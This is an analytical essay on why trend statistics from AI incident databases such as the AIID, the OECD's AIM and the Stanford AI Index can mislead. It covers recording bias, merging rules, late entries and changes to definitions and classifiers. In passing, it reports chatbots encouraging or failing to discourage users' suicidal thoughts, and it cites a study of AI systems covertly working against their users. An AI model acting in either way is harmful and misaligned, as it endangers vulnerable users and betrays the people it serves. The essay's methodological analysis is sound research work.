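A constant recording bias doesn't change the growth rate of a single class, but it may change the growth rate of a total that combines classes. Suppose the database always records 50% of harms, 10% of near misses and 1% of test failures. In the example, it would have 50 + 30 + 6 = 86 entries in year 1 and 60 + 45 + 18 = 123 in year 2, an increase of 43%, compared with 137% for the events themselves. The recorded total grows more slowly because the database records a larger share of harms than of the other classes, and harms grew most slowly.

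When the database records a constant share of each class's incidents over time, the pooled trend is accurate if that share is the same for every class or if all the classes grow at the same rate. Real data are unlikely to meet either condition.

The same thing can happen inside a class that looks uniform. "Harm" covers both robotaxi crashes, which reporters are likely to notice, and wrongly refused loans, which they probably won't. Suppose the 100 harms in year 1 are 20 crashes and 80 refused loans, and the database records 80% of the crashes and 10% of the refused loans, giving 24 entries. In year 2 there are 10 crashes and 110 refused loans, so the database has 19 entries. Harm has risen by 20% and the count has fallen by 21%, although the counting rule and the recording rates haven't changed.

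Splitting harms into narrower classes lets readers see a separate trend for each class. But it also leaves fewer entries in each, and a rise from two entries to four is very little evidence of a trend.

### Merging and splitting events

The model assumes one record per recorded event. If some events have more than one, it needs another factor, the average number of records per recorded event. Like p, this factor cancels out of the growth rate if it stays the same. In the example, a database that each year accidentally enters 10% of harms twice would go from 110 to 132 records, again a rise of 20%.

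Merging distorts the trend when it affects one year more than another. Suppose 21 of the 120 harms in year 2 come from one scam network, and editors merge them into one record. The count for year 2 is then 100, the same as in year 1, so the data show no growth. Suppose instead that the editors record every victim separately, and 30 of the year's harms each lead to a lawsuit that they mistakenly record as a new event. The count is then 150, and the growth rate is 50%.

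Some events have no natural unit for counting. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident, or divide it by year or by family. Each choice is defensible, but they would produce very different totals.

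*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), an earlier proposal for the AIID, took merging further. It suggested filing repeated, similar events as "variants" under one incident number, partly to save editors work. Each variant would have its own number after the incident's, so every event could still be recorded separately. But counting only the incident numbers would measure how often new kinds of failure appear. If 50 of the 120 harms in year 2 repeated failures already numbered in year 1, only 70 new incident numbers would appear, and the count would fall 30% from year 1.

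Software that merges records can leave reports of the same event separate or combine reports of different events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems covertly working against their users, describes how the second error can happen. If one post resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the software groups all three, even if the first and third have little in common. It could therefore count several users' separate data losses from the same AI product as one incident. To catch such errors, the researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand.

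*Whose Risks Count?* keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This makes sense for a study of individual cases, since a later reader can still remove a duplicate, but it also raises the total. For a trend, the direction of the error matters less than whether the error stays the same from year to year.

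A counting rule can change a real total slightly or several times over. The insurance blueprint removed duplicates from a database of AI lawsuits, which reduced the number of entries only from 415 to 411. It also left out a bulk action from 2024, in which OpenAI took down shared ChatGPT links after dropping the feature. Including that action would have made the 2024 count of actions OpenAI took on its own initiative more than five times as large, and any growth in 2025 would have been much harder to see.

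The chatbot study in *A pragmatic classification framework* also searched two databases for cases of the harm it was estimating. The results depend heavily on what one counts:

| Source and unit | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

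The number of entries in AIM grew almost tenfold, but the number of cases behind them only tripled. In the AIID, the estimated number of instances of harm grew at least 5,000-fold, almost entirely because of two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Three of the AIID's twelve entries for 2025 described safety tests, so the increase from 2 to 12 entries also combines tests with other kinds of events.

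### Why the latest year looks low

Late entries, like the 2023 stroke that the AIID added in 2026, keep raising the totals for past years.

Suppose editors enter 80% of a year's harms by the following spring and the rest over the next twelve months. In the spring after year 2, the example's database has all 100 harms from year 1 but only 96 of the 120 from year 2, so it shows a 4% fall when harm has risen by 20%. One remedy is to compare the counts as they stood in the spring after each year. Those counts are 80 and 96, which give the correct 20% rise.

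Stanford HAI's annual reports show how late entries can affect growth rates. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave the AIID's total for 2023 as 123. A year later, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2025) gave 233 for 2024 and described it as a rise of 56.4%. That implies a total for 2023 of about 149, so late entries had raised the original figure by about 21%. The 56.4% compares a new count for 2024 with a 2023 count that had an extra year to collect late entries. Comparing the first published count for each year, 123 and 233, gives growth of 89%.

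Stanford HAI's 2026 edition shows incidents rising 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, apparently the same pace as the year before. But the 2024 figure was unchanged from the previous edition, even though old events are regularly added to the AIID. If Stanford HAI carried the old number over, the 55% compares counts made equally soon after each year ended, and growth on that basis had slowed from 89% to 55%. If Stanford HAI recounted 2024 and got 233 again, the 2024 count had more time to include late additions than the 2025 count, so 55% is probably too low. The published totals do not show which explanation is right.

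Another remedy is "nowcasting", which divides a recent count by the share of events usually entered by that point. In the example, dividing 96 by 0.8 gives 120. This works only while the delay stays the same. If editors work faster and enter 90% of events by spring, the count is 108, and dividing by 0.8 gives 135, so the corrected series shows growth of 35% instead of 20%.

Reporting delays also differ between kinds of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that reports of self-driving incidents lagged the events by 170 days on average, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Deepfakes will therefore make up too large a share of the most recent months in a combined total.

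The choice of date can move events between years even when no reports arrive late. Among incidents for which *Whose Risks Count?* had both dates, the date under which a database listed the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them the gap was more than 485 days. A harm that began in October could easily count towards the following year. The study also dated incidents to 1 January when only the year was known, which inflates the first-quarter count.

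*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that self-driving car incidents rose significantly from 2014 to 2025 when counted by the date they happened, but declined when counted by the date they were reported. The rise also depended on the statistical method, because a simple straight-line fit to the counts by incident date was flat.

### What the counts alone cannot identify

In the example, a database that recorded 10 harms in year 1 and 18 in year 2 was consistent with a 20% rise in harm. It is consistent with many other histories as well:

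| Share recorded, year 1 | Share recorded, year 2 | Harms, year 1 | Harms, year 2 | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| 10% | 15% | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100 | 90 | −10% |

Collecting more records in the same way would not reveal which row is true. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) models the true number of events as random with mean λ and gives each event a probability π of being recorded. The recorded count then has mean π × λ. Doubling λ and halving π leaves that product unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) calls separating the event rate from the reporting probability "very difficult".

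The counts still set some limits on the true figures. If a recorded count rises, harm must have risen too unless the share recorded grew by at least the same percentage. For the AIID's 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 to reflect no increase in harm, the share recorded would have had to grow by at least 55%, provided that the database kept merging events in the same way. A reader can then judge whether such a jump in recording is believable. Recorded counts also give a minimum for the true number, but only if each record is a separate, real event. AIM's 77 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm weren't a minimum for 2025, since they contained three individual cases.

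Going further requires information from outside the database. Stoner and colleagues, who studied tuberculosis in Brazil, describe two options. One is to find some places or periods with complete reporting, where π is known to be 1. The other is to start with a well-founded range for the average reporting rate. For Brazil, this range could be based on a World Health Organization estimate that the country detected between 84% and 91% of cases in 2012–2014.

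Some researchers have tried to estimate reporting rates from counts over time. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) warns that such estimates depend on correctly specifying how the true number of cases in each period relates to earlier numbers. Infectious diseases offer at least a biological reason for such a link, but it is much less clear why wrongful arrests in March would affect the number in April.

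Data on media attention also can't show by themselves whether incidents or reporting increased. Stoner and colleagues show that their model can't automatically separate variables that affect the number of events from those that affect the chance of recording them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity. Searches may well rise because press attention grows, but they may also rise because more people are being deceived. In that case, the adjustment would remove some of the real increase in incidents.

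California's collision reports are outside evidence that could help, because they allow an estimate of how many self-driving incidents the AIID misses. But p varies by class of event, so the figure for crashes can't be used for other classes. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, while someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

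## Recorded changes to definitions and methods

The three most widely quoted series on AI incidents have all changed since 2020. The AIID's editors have rewritten its definitions, the OECD has replaced the software that sorts news for AIM, and Stanford HAI has switched the AI Index from one database to another. Measuring the effect of such a change requires counting the same events under the old and new rules, and none of these changes came with such a count. Readers can often work out whether a change raised or lowered the total, but rarely by how much.

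### The AIID at its launch

The AIID opened in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund. The Partnership's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, describes a collection of cases in which intelligent systems caused "safety, fairness, or other real-world problems". The abstract of *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, also mentions only failures experienced in the real world. Under that wording, a near miss would not count. But the definition in the paper's published version (McGregor, 2021) covers both actual harm and harm that AI "very nearly caused".

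This probably wasn't a change of rule, though it looks like one made within months of the launch. The published version has the same abstract, and near misses entered the collection early. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives Incident 8, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as an example of near harm.

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database (AIID) partly on aviation records, which separate accidents from incidents. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident unless it burns somebody, which makes it an accident. The AIID used "incident" for both, so its totals have mixed harms and near misses from the beginning.

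The first rule for what counted as AI was also broad. According to The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, it covered deterministic algorithms, such as the flight-control software involved in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Atherton and McGregor now define AI by capabilities such as prediction, perception and reasoning. Software that follows a few fixed rules fits that definition less well, and an editor might reject the Boeing crashes today. If so, the early counts include a kind of event that recent counts exclude, which would make growth look slightly slower than it was.

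The problem is bigger for the years before 2020, because the first records came from informal lists of AI failures that researchers and consultants had kept and then donated. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index reported that incidents had grown more than twentyfold since 2013. There were 123 recorded incidents in 2023, so the 2013 count was six or fewer. People remembered or found those early incidents years later, while the 2023 incidents came from a working database with public submissions and regular editors. Some of the rise must be due to that difference, but the counts can't show how much.

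### Issues and variants in 2022

By 2022 the AIID's editors had a backlog of submissions that described real risks but did not qualify as incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam gave three examples in the blog version of *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, posted that December. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another was an article on deepfakes in online dating that described no specific case. The third reported that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, though nobody had yet exploited this weakness. Editors could publish such reports under the new category of "issue" without adding to the incident count.

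*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* discusses a harder case, in which the AIID had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints but knew of no misidentification. Editors were holding the reports until a misidentification came to light, when they could add all of them to a new incident. They could instead have treated the system's presence as a harm to Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The paper raises the objection that human guards might impose the same harms without the software, in which case the AI would not meet the requirement of having made a difference.

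Suppose journalists later document 200 misidentifications at the checkpoints. The number of recorded incidents would depend on the counting rule. If editors wait for a specific event, the count is zero until the first misidentification. If they accept the argument about privacy, it is one from the start. If they record each misidentification separately, it reaches 200. The paper proposes filing repeated events as "variants", which would leave one incident with 199 variants.

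The wording of the main definitions changed as well:

| Source | Incident | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| McGregor, 2021 | AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm" | No such category |
| *Indexing AI Risks*, November 2022 | "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" | Alleged harm by an AI system, where the harm "has yet to occur or be detected" |
| *Lessons for Editors*, September 2024 | Adds "to people, property, or the environment" | Adds "or near harm" |
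| Atherton and McGregor, October 2026 | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |

The 2022 definition of an incident is worded more broadly than the first. It requires only an alleged harm in which AI is "implicated", whereas the earlier one required harm to have occurred. The change may have made little difference in practice, because the launch collection already included the Boeing crashes, and McGregor acknowledged that people disagreed about how far the technology was to blame for them.

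The words "or near harm" were added to the definition of an issue at some point between December 2022 and September 2024, before the 2026 revision. The change directly affects the number of issues counted, a total that hardly anyone quotes.

Creating the issue category may have lowered the incident count slightly, because editors could file doubtful submissions as issues instead of having to admit or reject them. Nobody has measured the effect, and the category could instead have raised the count if having an issue on file makes editors more likely to open an incident once somebody gets hurt.

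The AIID may still make a larger change. *Lessons for Editors* says that the AIID will align its "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, so full alignment would remove every near harm from the AIID's incident total. Atherton and McGregor's guide, published two years later, still counts near harms as incidents.

Variants seem to have had little effect on the incident total so far. In 2024 *Lessons for Editors* still called them a "potential way" to index repeated events, and noted that the AIID had several separate entries for crashes involving the same car models. The 2026 guide makes two changes with opposite effects. It requires substantially similar causative factors rather than "the same causative factors", which would turn more events into variants, but it also lets editors open a new incident if filing the event as a variant would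 obscure distinct people, places or official responses.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed variants partly because they expected generative AI to make the curve of incidents "soon become vertical". Stanford HAI's first count for 2023 was only 32.3% above 2022. Readers cannot tell from the total whether the expected surge in harm failed to occur or a small team of editors could record only a fraction of it.

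### Version 2 of the guide

Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide is dated 1 October 2026, but the version history gives no date for version 1. They write that the new version incorporates practice that editors had developed over time. The rules therefore began no later than that date, and some are much older.

The rule on campaigns, for example, allows one record for a coordinated operation and another for an event within it. *Lessons for Editors* shows that the AIID was already doing something similar in 2024. It had a broad record for Russia's use of AI disinformation to erode Western support for Ukraine, and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The count may therefore not jump much in October 2026. It could still rise, because a single news report can now support two records. Atherton and McGregor limit this by telling editors not to open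 a record for every post, image or victim in a campaign.

Under the guide, editors apply the new rules to an older record only when they are already revising it. Wider clean-ups need a defined scope and a change record that would let someone reverse them. This prevents sudden changes to the historical data, but for years the database will contain entries made under different rules. Editors may also reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so the total for a past year can fall as well as rise.

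Mixing older and newer records matters most for breakdowns by company or type of system. Version 2 expands the standard vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants, and requires editors to tag the system in every new incident if the evidence allows. An older record may lack the tag even if an agent caused the harm. Suppose 40 incidents a year involve agents, and editors tagged only 10 of them in 2025 but tag all of them from 2027. A chart of agent incidents would show a fourfold rise with no change in the number of events. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two entries for the same company also changes its count without any change in real events.

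### Changes in practice that the written rules miss

Several sources record the AIID's size at different dates. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* gives the size around launch, the 2022 and 2024 papers give rounded minimums, and the 2025 figures come from the public-health study of AI incidents discussed earlier.

| Date | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the launch in 2020 | 77 | 1,174 | 15.2 |
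| November 2022 | More than 300 | More than 2,000 | About 7 |
| September 2024 | More than 750 | More than 3,000 | About 4 |
| 13 October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 |

The average incident in the AIID had 15 reports at launch and about four by 2024, although no definition required this change. The decline began early, as the database gained roughly 830 reports and 220 incidents between its launch and late 2022, or fewer than four reports per new incident.

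McGregor noted in 2021 that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. This would suggest that the database began with famous cases and later added lesser-known ones, which would raise the count even if the number of harms stayed the same. Another possible explanation is that editors collected articles more thoroughly when they had only 77 incidents to maintain. The ratio is consistent with both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

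The apparent growth in incidents also depends on when editors entered them. The December 2022 blog post says that the number of incidents more than doubled that year, and its chart ends slightly above 400, so the AIID must have added at least 200 records in 2022. But Stanford HAI's 2024 edition implies only 93 recorded incidents that took place in 2022. More than half of the records that editors added that year must therefore have described older events. A chart of the database's size would show a sharp rise in 2022, while a chart by year of event would spread many of those records over the previous decade.

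### The OECD's new classifier

The OECD released a test version of AIM in 2023, when it was still called the AI Incidents Monitor. *Event Registry data*, an archived OECD note, describes the method AIM used until November 2024. Software looked for sentences that mentioned two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and classified each sentence by whether it described an AI incident involving both. It used RoBERTa, an early and fairly small language model, trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 examples of similar text that did not describe one.

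The switch changed what the software reads and what it looks for:

| | Until November 2024 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa, trained on labelled examples | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, applying the OECD's definitions |
| Text it judges | Single sentences | A summary of the event, then each article |
| Events it should admit | Unexpected or unintended events with harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance" | Events that led to harm or plausibly could |
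| Hazards | The lowest of four levels of severity | A separate category |

The new definition is narrower for malfunctions. A delivery robot that left its route without affecting anyone would have met the old definition, as a deviation from expected performance, but would now count only if the malfunction could at least plausibly have led to harm. The new definition is wider for deliberate misuse. A voice-cloning fraud is neither unexpected nor unintended from the fraudster's point of view, so a strict reader could have excluded it before 2024, but it now plainly counts. Malfunctions and misuse may well have grown at different rates, in which case the switch would have changed AIM's trend as well as its level.

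In a test on 245 incidents and 94 similar non-incidents, the old classifier found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the items it flagged were real incidents. These percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents. False alarms could have made up a much larger share of what it flagged in actual use, because incidents made up 72% of the test, whereas only a small percentage of AI news events pass AIM's current filter. However, ordinary news should also be easier to reject than the deliberately difficult test examples. The OECD's description of the current method gives no equivalent accuracy figures, so the accuracy of the two methods can't be compared.

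The old model was worse at judging severity, scoring 76 out of 100, and severity separated hazards from actual harm. A series taken from AIM before November 2024 that counted only actual harms therefore contained many classification errors. The number that remain depends on how much the OECD has re-labelled. The OECD says it is re-labelling everything AIM collected before the switch, but gives no completion date.

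Re-labelling could itself introduce bias. The OECD describes it as applying the new method to incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If that is all it covers, the new models can remove false alarms from the earlier records but can't add events that the old software missed. Counts for the early years would then fall while counts for recent years included everything the new models find, so growth would look faster than it was. Running the new models on all the old news articles would avoid this.

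Press coverage can affect AIM's counts under the new method in two ways. First, AIM labels each event by majority vote among the articles about it. If an AI system injures a patient, and one newspaper reports the injury while two others write about what such systems might do next, AIM could file the event as a hazard rather than an incident. More speculative coverage could therefore lower the incident count without any change in harm. Second, AIM has a four-day limit on adding articles to an event. Lawsuits and official inquiries usually come months later, so as more AI harms reach the courts, AIM's total may rise partly because it counts some of them again. No one has published a measurement of either effect.

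The word "Hazards" was added to the monitor's name some time after the switch. OECD's *AI Incidents* (2024), the description of an event held on 12 December 2024, still uses the old name. The old method also counted potential harm, so the new name describes the contents better but does not reflect a wider scope. People who quoted the total as a number of incidents before the name changed were already including hazards, though the old name made this less clear.

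The same event description refers to a "sharp increase since 2022" in incidents and hazards. It appeared about a month after the switch, so the series behind it probably combined two methods. Stanford HAI's chart of AIM's monthly incidents, which runs from 2020 to January 2026, also spans the November 2024 switch. Media-reported harm probably did grow over those years, since the AIID's counts rose too, but comparing AIM's counts before and after the switch is not a reliable way to measure how much.

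OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A change in counting rules that raises every theme by the same proportion does not alter these shares. The 2024 switch probably did not affect all themes equally, because it treated misuse and malfunction differently, but it should still have distorted the shares less than the raw totals.

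### The AI Index and its moving totals

Stanford HAI changed databases between its 2023 and 2024 editions. The 2023 edition used AIAAIC and reported a 26-fold rise in incidents and controversies between 2012 and 2021. The 2024 edition used the AIID and reported a rise of more than twentyfold between 2013 and 2023. The two figures come from different collections, one of which accepts public disputes with no identified injury, so comparing them does not show that growth stalled. The chart that Our World in Data republishes now uses AIID numbers but still has "controversies" in its title, probably a leftover from AIAAIC.

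Since then the source has stayed the same, which makes it possible to measure late entry by comparing editions:

| Edition | Latest year | Year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 for 2023 | 93 for 2022 (implied) |
| 2025 | 233 for 2024 | 149 for 2023 (implied) |
| 2026 | 362 for 2025 | 233 for 2024 |

The implied figures come from the growth rates published in the 2024 edition and in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 21% rise in the 2023 total, calculated earlier, is a net gain of 26 records in a year. If editors also removed or merged some records from 2023, they must have added more than 26. The 2026 edition's chart includes 2023 but labels only the bar for 2025, so it does not show whether the 2023 total kept rising.

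The 32.3% growth that Stanford HAI reported for 2023 has the same flaw as the 56.4%, because the 2022 total had an extra year to collect late entries. If those entries had raised the 2022 total by 21%, its first count would have been about 77, and growth between first counts would have been about 60%. This estimate is rough because it uses the following year's rate of late entry.

The 2026 edition repeats the figure of 233 incidents for 2024. A recount would have produced the same number only if additions and removals for 2024 had cancelled out exactly, which seems unlikely given how the AIID grew. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used a download of all 874 incidents in the AIID on 13 January 2025. By 13 October there were 1,200, and Atherton counted another 108 entries from November to the end of January 2026. That makes at least 434 additions in about a year,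 compared with Stanford HAI's 362 incidents for 2025. Some of the other 72 or more may have been events from January 2026, or events from 2025 that editors entered after Stanford HAI took its data, but others were probably events from 2024 and earlier.

So Stanford HAI most likely carried the old figure over. Its 55% growth rate for 2025 is therefore comparable with the 89% between first counts a year earlier, not with the published 56.4%. If the 2024 count had grown by 21%, to about 282, and Stanford HAI had used that new total, it would have reported growth of only 28% from the same events.

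### Changes without a date

Some potentially important changes have no public date. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls its criteria "adaptive" and says that editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Each new rule may have moved the threshold for inclusion a little, but the version history covers six years of rules with only two versions.

AIM's intake is similarly unclear. In its launch post, the OECD described 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The archived note on the old method gives 150,000 English-language articles a day, and the current description gives 150,000 articles without specifying a language. These may be loose descriptions of one service, or its coverage may have changed. Adding a language would bring in new events immediately. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model could also change which events are classed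 as incidents and which as hazards. The OECD's description of its method has no version history, so readers can't use it to look up when such a change was made.

The AIID's changes are easier to reconstruct because it publishes downloadable snapshots of the full database. A researcher could compare two snapshots to list every record that editors added, removed, merged or re-dated between them, and so measure late entry for each year and type of harm. The same test for AIM would need a copy of its entries from before November 2024. Anyone with such a copy could check how many of those events remained under the new classifier and how many changed from incident to hazard.

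## The same harms counted by different databases and coders

Between 2024 and 2026, the press reported the suicides of several people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. The AIID and AIM both hold records of such cases, so researchers can compare their counts of the same harm over the same period. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues made this comparison for the United States in 2024 and 2025, and estimated the harm separately from company data. The databases gave different totals, and neither was close to the separate estimate.

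### Fixing the question

Mengesha and colleagues begin with the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. They adapted the template from medicine, where researchers frame a question by patient, intervention, comparison and outcome.

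In this case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

The unit is therefore a conversation rather than a person, and one user can have many harmful conversations. A conversation counts as harmful even if the user is not physically harmed. Reporters rarely hear about these conversations unless somebody dies or sues, so a news-based database will miss nearly all of them.

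### What the two databases returned

For the AIID, a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) read each record's title, description and named parties. It marked whether the record matched the subject and the risk event, and gave a minimum and maximum number of harms. A script then added up the harms in the matching records.

The two matching records for 2024 were both individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, only six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The other six were three safety tests and three composite stories. One composite was a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a service offering chatbot personas. The other two, about OpenAI's users and harmful personas, accounted for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms estimated for that year.

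AIM has no bulk download, so the researchers collected results in batches of up to 100. They kept US entries about chatbots or content generation that involved death, physical injury or psychological harm. Removing duplicates and composite stories then cut the matches from eight to one for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025.

Counting only individual cases brings the databases closer together. Both counts triple, from two to six in the AIID and from one to three in AIM. In 2025, the AIID also has twice as many cases as AIM, from less than a sixth as many entries. But these counts are tiny, and if such cases were equally likely in both years, the AIID's eight cases would still split at least six to two in favour of 2025 about one time in seven.

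The study's procedure is to draw no conclusion about a trend if either year has fewer than three matching records, and the AIID had two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. This is true, but by their own rule the AIID figures add no support for that estimate.

They asked the same kind of question about three other harms:

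| Harm | AIID: matching records | AIID: estimated harms | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams in the US, 2024 and 2025 | 13, then 21 | 13–1,101, then 23–970,166 | FBI: about 48,000, then 73,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds |
| Wrongful US arrests after facial recognition, 2022 and 2024 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 15–71 | American Civil Liberties Union: 2 documented cases in each year |
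| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms, years to October 2024 and October 2025 | 1, then 2 | 1, then 11–42 | Verizon: 117, then 50 breaches of all kinds |

The arrests show most clearly how far records and estimated harms can diverge. The AIID's count stayed at six and the civil liberties group's at two, while the estimated harms at least doubled. The study judged all three trends unclassifiable. Even the fall in Verizon's figures probably reflects which organisations contributed data that year, because breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

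### Estimating the conversations

No public source counts harmful chatbot conversations directly, so the researchers estimated the number. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. The researchers scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, and got about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to every chatbot in both years to get their measure of exposure, about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

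To estimate how many conversations went badly, the researchers used OpenAI's scores for its own models. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the failure rate falls from 60% to about a third.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out when calculating the average failure rate. That rate would still have dropped to about 40% if use had stayed flat in 2025. The figure of 243 million weekly users looks high, since the study puts the number of American adults online at about 249 million, and people who use several chatbots are probably counted more than once. Overcounting could badly distort the exposure and harm totals without changing whether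 the average failure rate rises or falls.

The finding depends much more on whether OpenAI's scores reflect real use. OpenAI measured them on conversations it called "challenging", and its models may do better in ordinary ones, in which case the study overstates harm in both years. But models do worse in long conversations, and some of the reported deaths followed long conversations. OpenAI also graded its own products.

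Applying the scores to other companies' chatbots is another large assumption. Google has not published comparable figures for Gemini, and companion chatbots popular with teenagers tend to agree with the user. But even if ChatGPT handled only 60% of conversations in 2025, the lowest share the researchers used, and no other chatbot improved, the overall failure rate would still have fallen from 60% to about 44%. For the rate to have stayed at 60%, the other chatbots would have had to fail in nearly every conversation. So if OpenAI's models improved as much as its scores suggest, harm per conversation very likely fell.

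The annual totals also don't show the rise and fall within 2025. The study's inputs imply about 30,600 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,200 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Harm peaked in July 2025 and returned to roughly its January 2024 level by December, though the yearly comparison shows a large increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a single period.

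### What the 58.6% means

The study sorts each pair of trends into one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain to show a clear direction, the harm is unclassifiable. A harm can be labelled "mitigating" while it is still growing, as the self-harm estimates show.

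The researchers allowed for error in each of the four estimates, assuming that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values within those ranges thousands of times and classified each draw. For the self-harm question, 58.6% of the draws came out as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

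The 58.6% is lower than the probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew, because the method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the draws disagree about direction. The published weights imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the resulting 68% between mitigating and escalating, and treats the rest as unclassifiable.

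The weight also depends heavily on the margins, which were rough judgements. With a margin of 1.1 on the harm figures instead of 2, the same estimates would give about 93% mitigating. The computer also drew harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. This exaggerates the effect of errors in user numbers, which should move both estimates together. It also means no margin directly represents the main doubt, how well OpenAI's test scores match real conversations.

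Self-driving cars are a firmer example, because US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated driving rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the model gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all autonomous driving, and the researchers averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, both still below the 2024 rate.

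### Other comparisons between databases

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers in both databases. AIM listed workers as affected in 600 US incidents since January 2023. A keyword search of the whole AIID found about 126 candidates, of which 57 turned out, on reading, to concern labour.

The tenfold gap is weak evidence of how many workers AI harmed. AIM had marked 35% of its 600 entries as future threats, whereas Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. AIM also counted people who build AI systems as workers. The results also depended on the search terms. All six AIID incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, compared with only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation". Many of the "compensation" matches concerned consumer settlements or the internal affairs of AI companies.

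Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AIID with AIAAIC. In May 2024, the AIID had 657 entries and AIAAIC had 905. They questioned whether three of six sample entries from AIAAIC would qualify as incidents under other definitions. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries are far too few to estimate how much of AIAAIC another database would reject.

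The two databases shared only six data fields: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. None of these fields records whether harm occurred, so anyone comparing actual harms across the two has to judge that from the descriptions.

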